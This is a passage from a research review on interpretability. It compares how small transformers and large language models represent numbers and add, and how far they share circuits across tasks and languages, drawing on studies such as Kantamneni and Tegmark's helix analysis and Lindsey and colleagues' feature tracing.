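Addition allows a more specific comparison, because small transformers had already suggested an algorithm to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that all three represent a number a with one straight line and four circles, a shape they call a generalized helix:

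h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the number's position, and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The brackets hold nine values, one for the line and two for each circle.

For example, a model could add 36 and 59 this way. On the circle with period 10, the last digits, 6 and 9, lie at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 36 and 59 lie at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The line gives the approximate size of the answer, which could distinguish 95 from 195.

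Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation, and with patching in only its main PCA directions. They also tried five other tasks:

| Task | Real activation | Fitted helix | Main PCA directions |
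|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The helix also recovers 95% of the effect for subtraction but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. Furuta and colleagues had found a similar pattern in small transformers, where embeddings trained on addition helped with subtraction and hindered multiplication. But the table shows only that GPT-J uses the same representation of a number for several tasks. Testing whether the tasks also share the calculation would require patching the later layers, where GPT-J combines the two numbers.

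In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices that represent the two numbers being added to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle blocks use the same trigonometric identities as small transformers, but they couldn't isolate this step. They also say that adding angles may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

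### Looking up digits and estimating the total

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the model that replaces its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced how these features influence one another on a single prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues found two paths in the model for 36 + 59. In the first, which estimates the total, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to one for a sum near 92. In the second, which handles the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to one for a sum that ends in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is closer to what the small transformers of Quirke and colleagues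 do than to what the traced features suggest.

The two accounts of addition are similar in that both combine an approximate size with exact information about the last digit. A feature for "6 plus 9" repeats every 10 in each number, as does the position on a circle of period 10. Part of the difference between the accounts may come from the tools used. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted sines and cosines, while Lindsey and colleagues trained features that are rarely active, which favours a separate feature for each pair of digits. The accounts still differ in that a lookup table needs an entry for every pair, while adding angles doesn't. Applying both methods to one model would show whether the two accounts describe the same computation.

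The feature for "6 plus 9" also gives better evidence of reuse than any of the overlap scores. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the same lookup served both ordinary sums and citations.

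The case studies don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues call them "existence proofs" and estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute also copies the original model imperfectly, so experiments on the model itself, such as the one with the citation, are stronger evidence than the traced paths.

Results from small transformers therefore correctly predicted that language models would place numbers on circles, and were probably also right that they would add the angles. They didn't predict the periods of those circles. The frequencies in models trained on modular addition vary from seed to seed, while the periods in the language models suit decimal notation. The results also didn't predict the line or the rough estimate, because estimating the size of a remainder modulo 97 isn't useful.

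How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it adds. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied read a two-digit number as a single token, so they don't have to carry between tokens. Gemma 2 reads each digit separately, so the carry circuits that Quirke and colleagues described may be a better guide to how it adds.

### Does sharing grow with model size?

A wide network might share fewer parts between tasks than a narrow one, because it has room to keep the tasks apart and gains less from reusing parts. But training may also be more likely to find a shared solution in a large network. Most of the recent evidence concerns languages.

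Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts. However, the study compared only two models.

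They also tested whether the languages use the shared features in the same way. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language and replaced its features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement needed about four times its normal strength to work, so the features may not be perfectly interchangeable. The experiment still tests reuse directly, as does copying a head's output from an addition into a subtraction.

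In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models were better at using knowledge from one language in another, though the gains shrank as size increased. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found less sharing between languages inside larger models. The probabilities that hidden layers gave to words in each language suggested that larger models tended to work in the language of the question, while smaller ones worked in a shared space close to English. These results may be compatible, because a model can share abstract features in its middle layers and still predict words in separate languages, and a larger model can know a fact well in each language without sharing much.

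Grammar allows a more controlled comparison. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how six models match a verb's ending to its subject in 29 languages. They copied each attention head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, such as "she" in place of "I", and measured how far this restored the right ending. They then compared the maps of important heads across languages.

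The maps were clearly similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar to those of languages whose verbs don't, such as Chinese. English falls in between, since its verbs change only in forms like "she walks", and its heads most resembled those of the other languages in these cases. This makes it less likely that the heads only process the prompt's format, which was the same in every language. Heads shared by two languages also had similar attention patterns.

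The comparison ignores the direction of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as shared. Copying a head's output from one language into another would test reuse more directly. Similarity between languages didn't rise or fall consistently with model size.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, languages shared more of the most important grammar features as training went on. Languages with the same script shared the most. Arabic and Hindi shared less, but they have other scripts and also make up only 5% and 2% of the training data, so the study can't separate the effect of script from the effect of the amount of training data.

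Similar representations don't require shared parts. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each trained on a single language and had no weights in common. Their representations had clearly higher CKA for matching sentences than for shuffled ones, and the difference grew with the amount of training data. So if larger multilingual models represent languages more similarly, this may be because they have learned each language better. Only tests that intervene on the shared parts can show that sharing has grown.

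### Architectures tuned for one task

Small models may also mislead because transformers suit some tasks much better than others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026) by tuning the architecture. They replaced the transformer's fixed nonlinear functions with flexible curves and trained these curves along with the weights on one task. They then froze the curves, reset the weights and trained the new architecture on either the same task or a different one.

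To keep the curves from fitting one particular network, Teney and colleagues trained the curves on examples that were not used to train the weights, and had eight networks with different seeds share the same curves.

The experiments covered eight algorithmic tasks, including addition modulo 97, four-digit addition, copying, and nested arithmetic. Architectures tuned for a task learned it faster and more reliably than a standard transformer, two to three times as fast for four-digit addition and nested arithmetic. But they rarely suited other tasks, and many did worse on them than the standard transformer. The benefits carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order.

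Tuning brought much smaller gains on English text and computer code. On a set of simple children's stories, it usually improved next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point. Architectures tuned for one of these datasets worked about as well on the others.

Teney and colleagues trained every network on a single task, so their results don't show whether two tasks that need different architectures would compete inside one network. They suggest tuning one architecture for several tasks at once as a next step. On some tasks, their tuned architectures stayed accurate at widths too small for a standard transformer to learn the task well. The learning transition that Both and colleagues measured in their experiments on model size therefore depends partly on how well a standard transformer suits arithmetic. A partner task that helps a poorly suited network may help less on text, where the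 standard transformer is already close to a good design.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny compared with current language models and that differences between architectures may vanish with more data.

### What small models can establish

Differences in how tasks are defined also limit what one can infer from small models. Experiments such as Xu's build the boundary between tasks into the design, whereas researchers working with ordinary text choose it afterwards. Li and Subramani treat colour questions and science questions as different tasks, but both are multiple-choice, and under RelP their circuits overlapped far more than most. It is unclear whether these are two tasks with a shared format or one task with two subjects.

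Experimenters also choose how often each task appears, and many give every task an equal share. In text, some tasks are thousands of times rarer than others, and developers often change the mixture late in training. OLMo-2-1B, another model that Li and Subramani examined, was trained on about four trillion tokens and then on about 51 billion tokens of selected data. During this short final phase, its accuracy on colour questions rose from 38% to 98%. The evidence of sharing changed too, as the model's circuits for colour questions became more consistent between examples and its circuits for naming people became less consistent.

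Many small models also train until they can learn nothing more. Xu's models train on the same few thousand number pairs over and over, and grokking may depend on this repetition. Language models usually train on most of their text only a few times, so their training may end at a stage that small models pass through.

The small models also learn few tasks, usually between two and sixteen, and with two tasks there is only one relation to study. In a model that learns thousands, a component that a particular pair of tasks gains nothing from sharing may still be worth keeping because many other tasks use it. The small models are simpler still because they have small vocabularies, often with a separate token for each number.

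Small models can still be informative about large ones. Experimenters can use a small model to establish a cause because they can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Singh and colleagues made in-context learning persist by changing which drawings appeared in the input, and no comparison of finished language models could have isolated that change so cleanly. A result from one small model can also refute a general claim. For example, alternating addition and subtraction did not help with addition, which is enough to reject the idea that the most similar partner task always helps most.

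Finding that two strategies compete in a two-layer transformer doesn't tell us how common such competition is in models trained on text. Studies of language models have a milder version of this problem. Li and Subramani tested no model above four billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a larger one might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. To estimate how common sharing is, one would need to draw many tasks from a model's training data, instead of picking six, and repeat the measurements at several model sizes.
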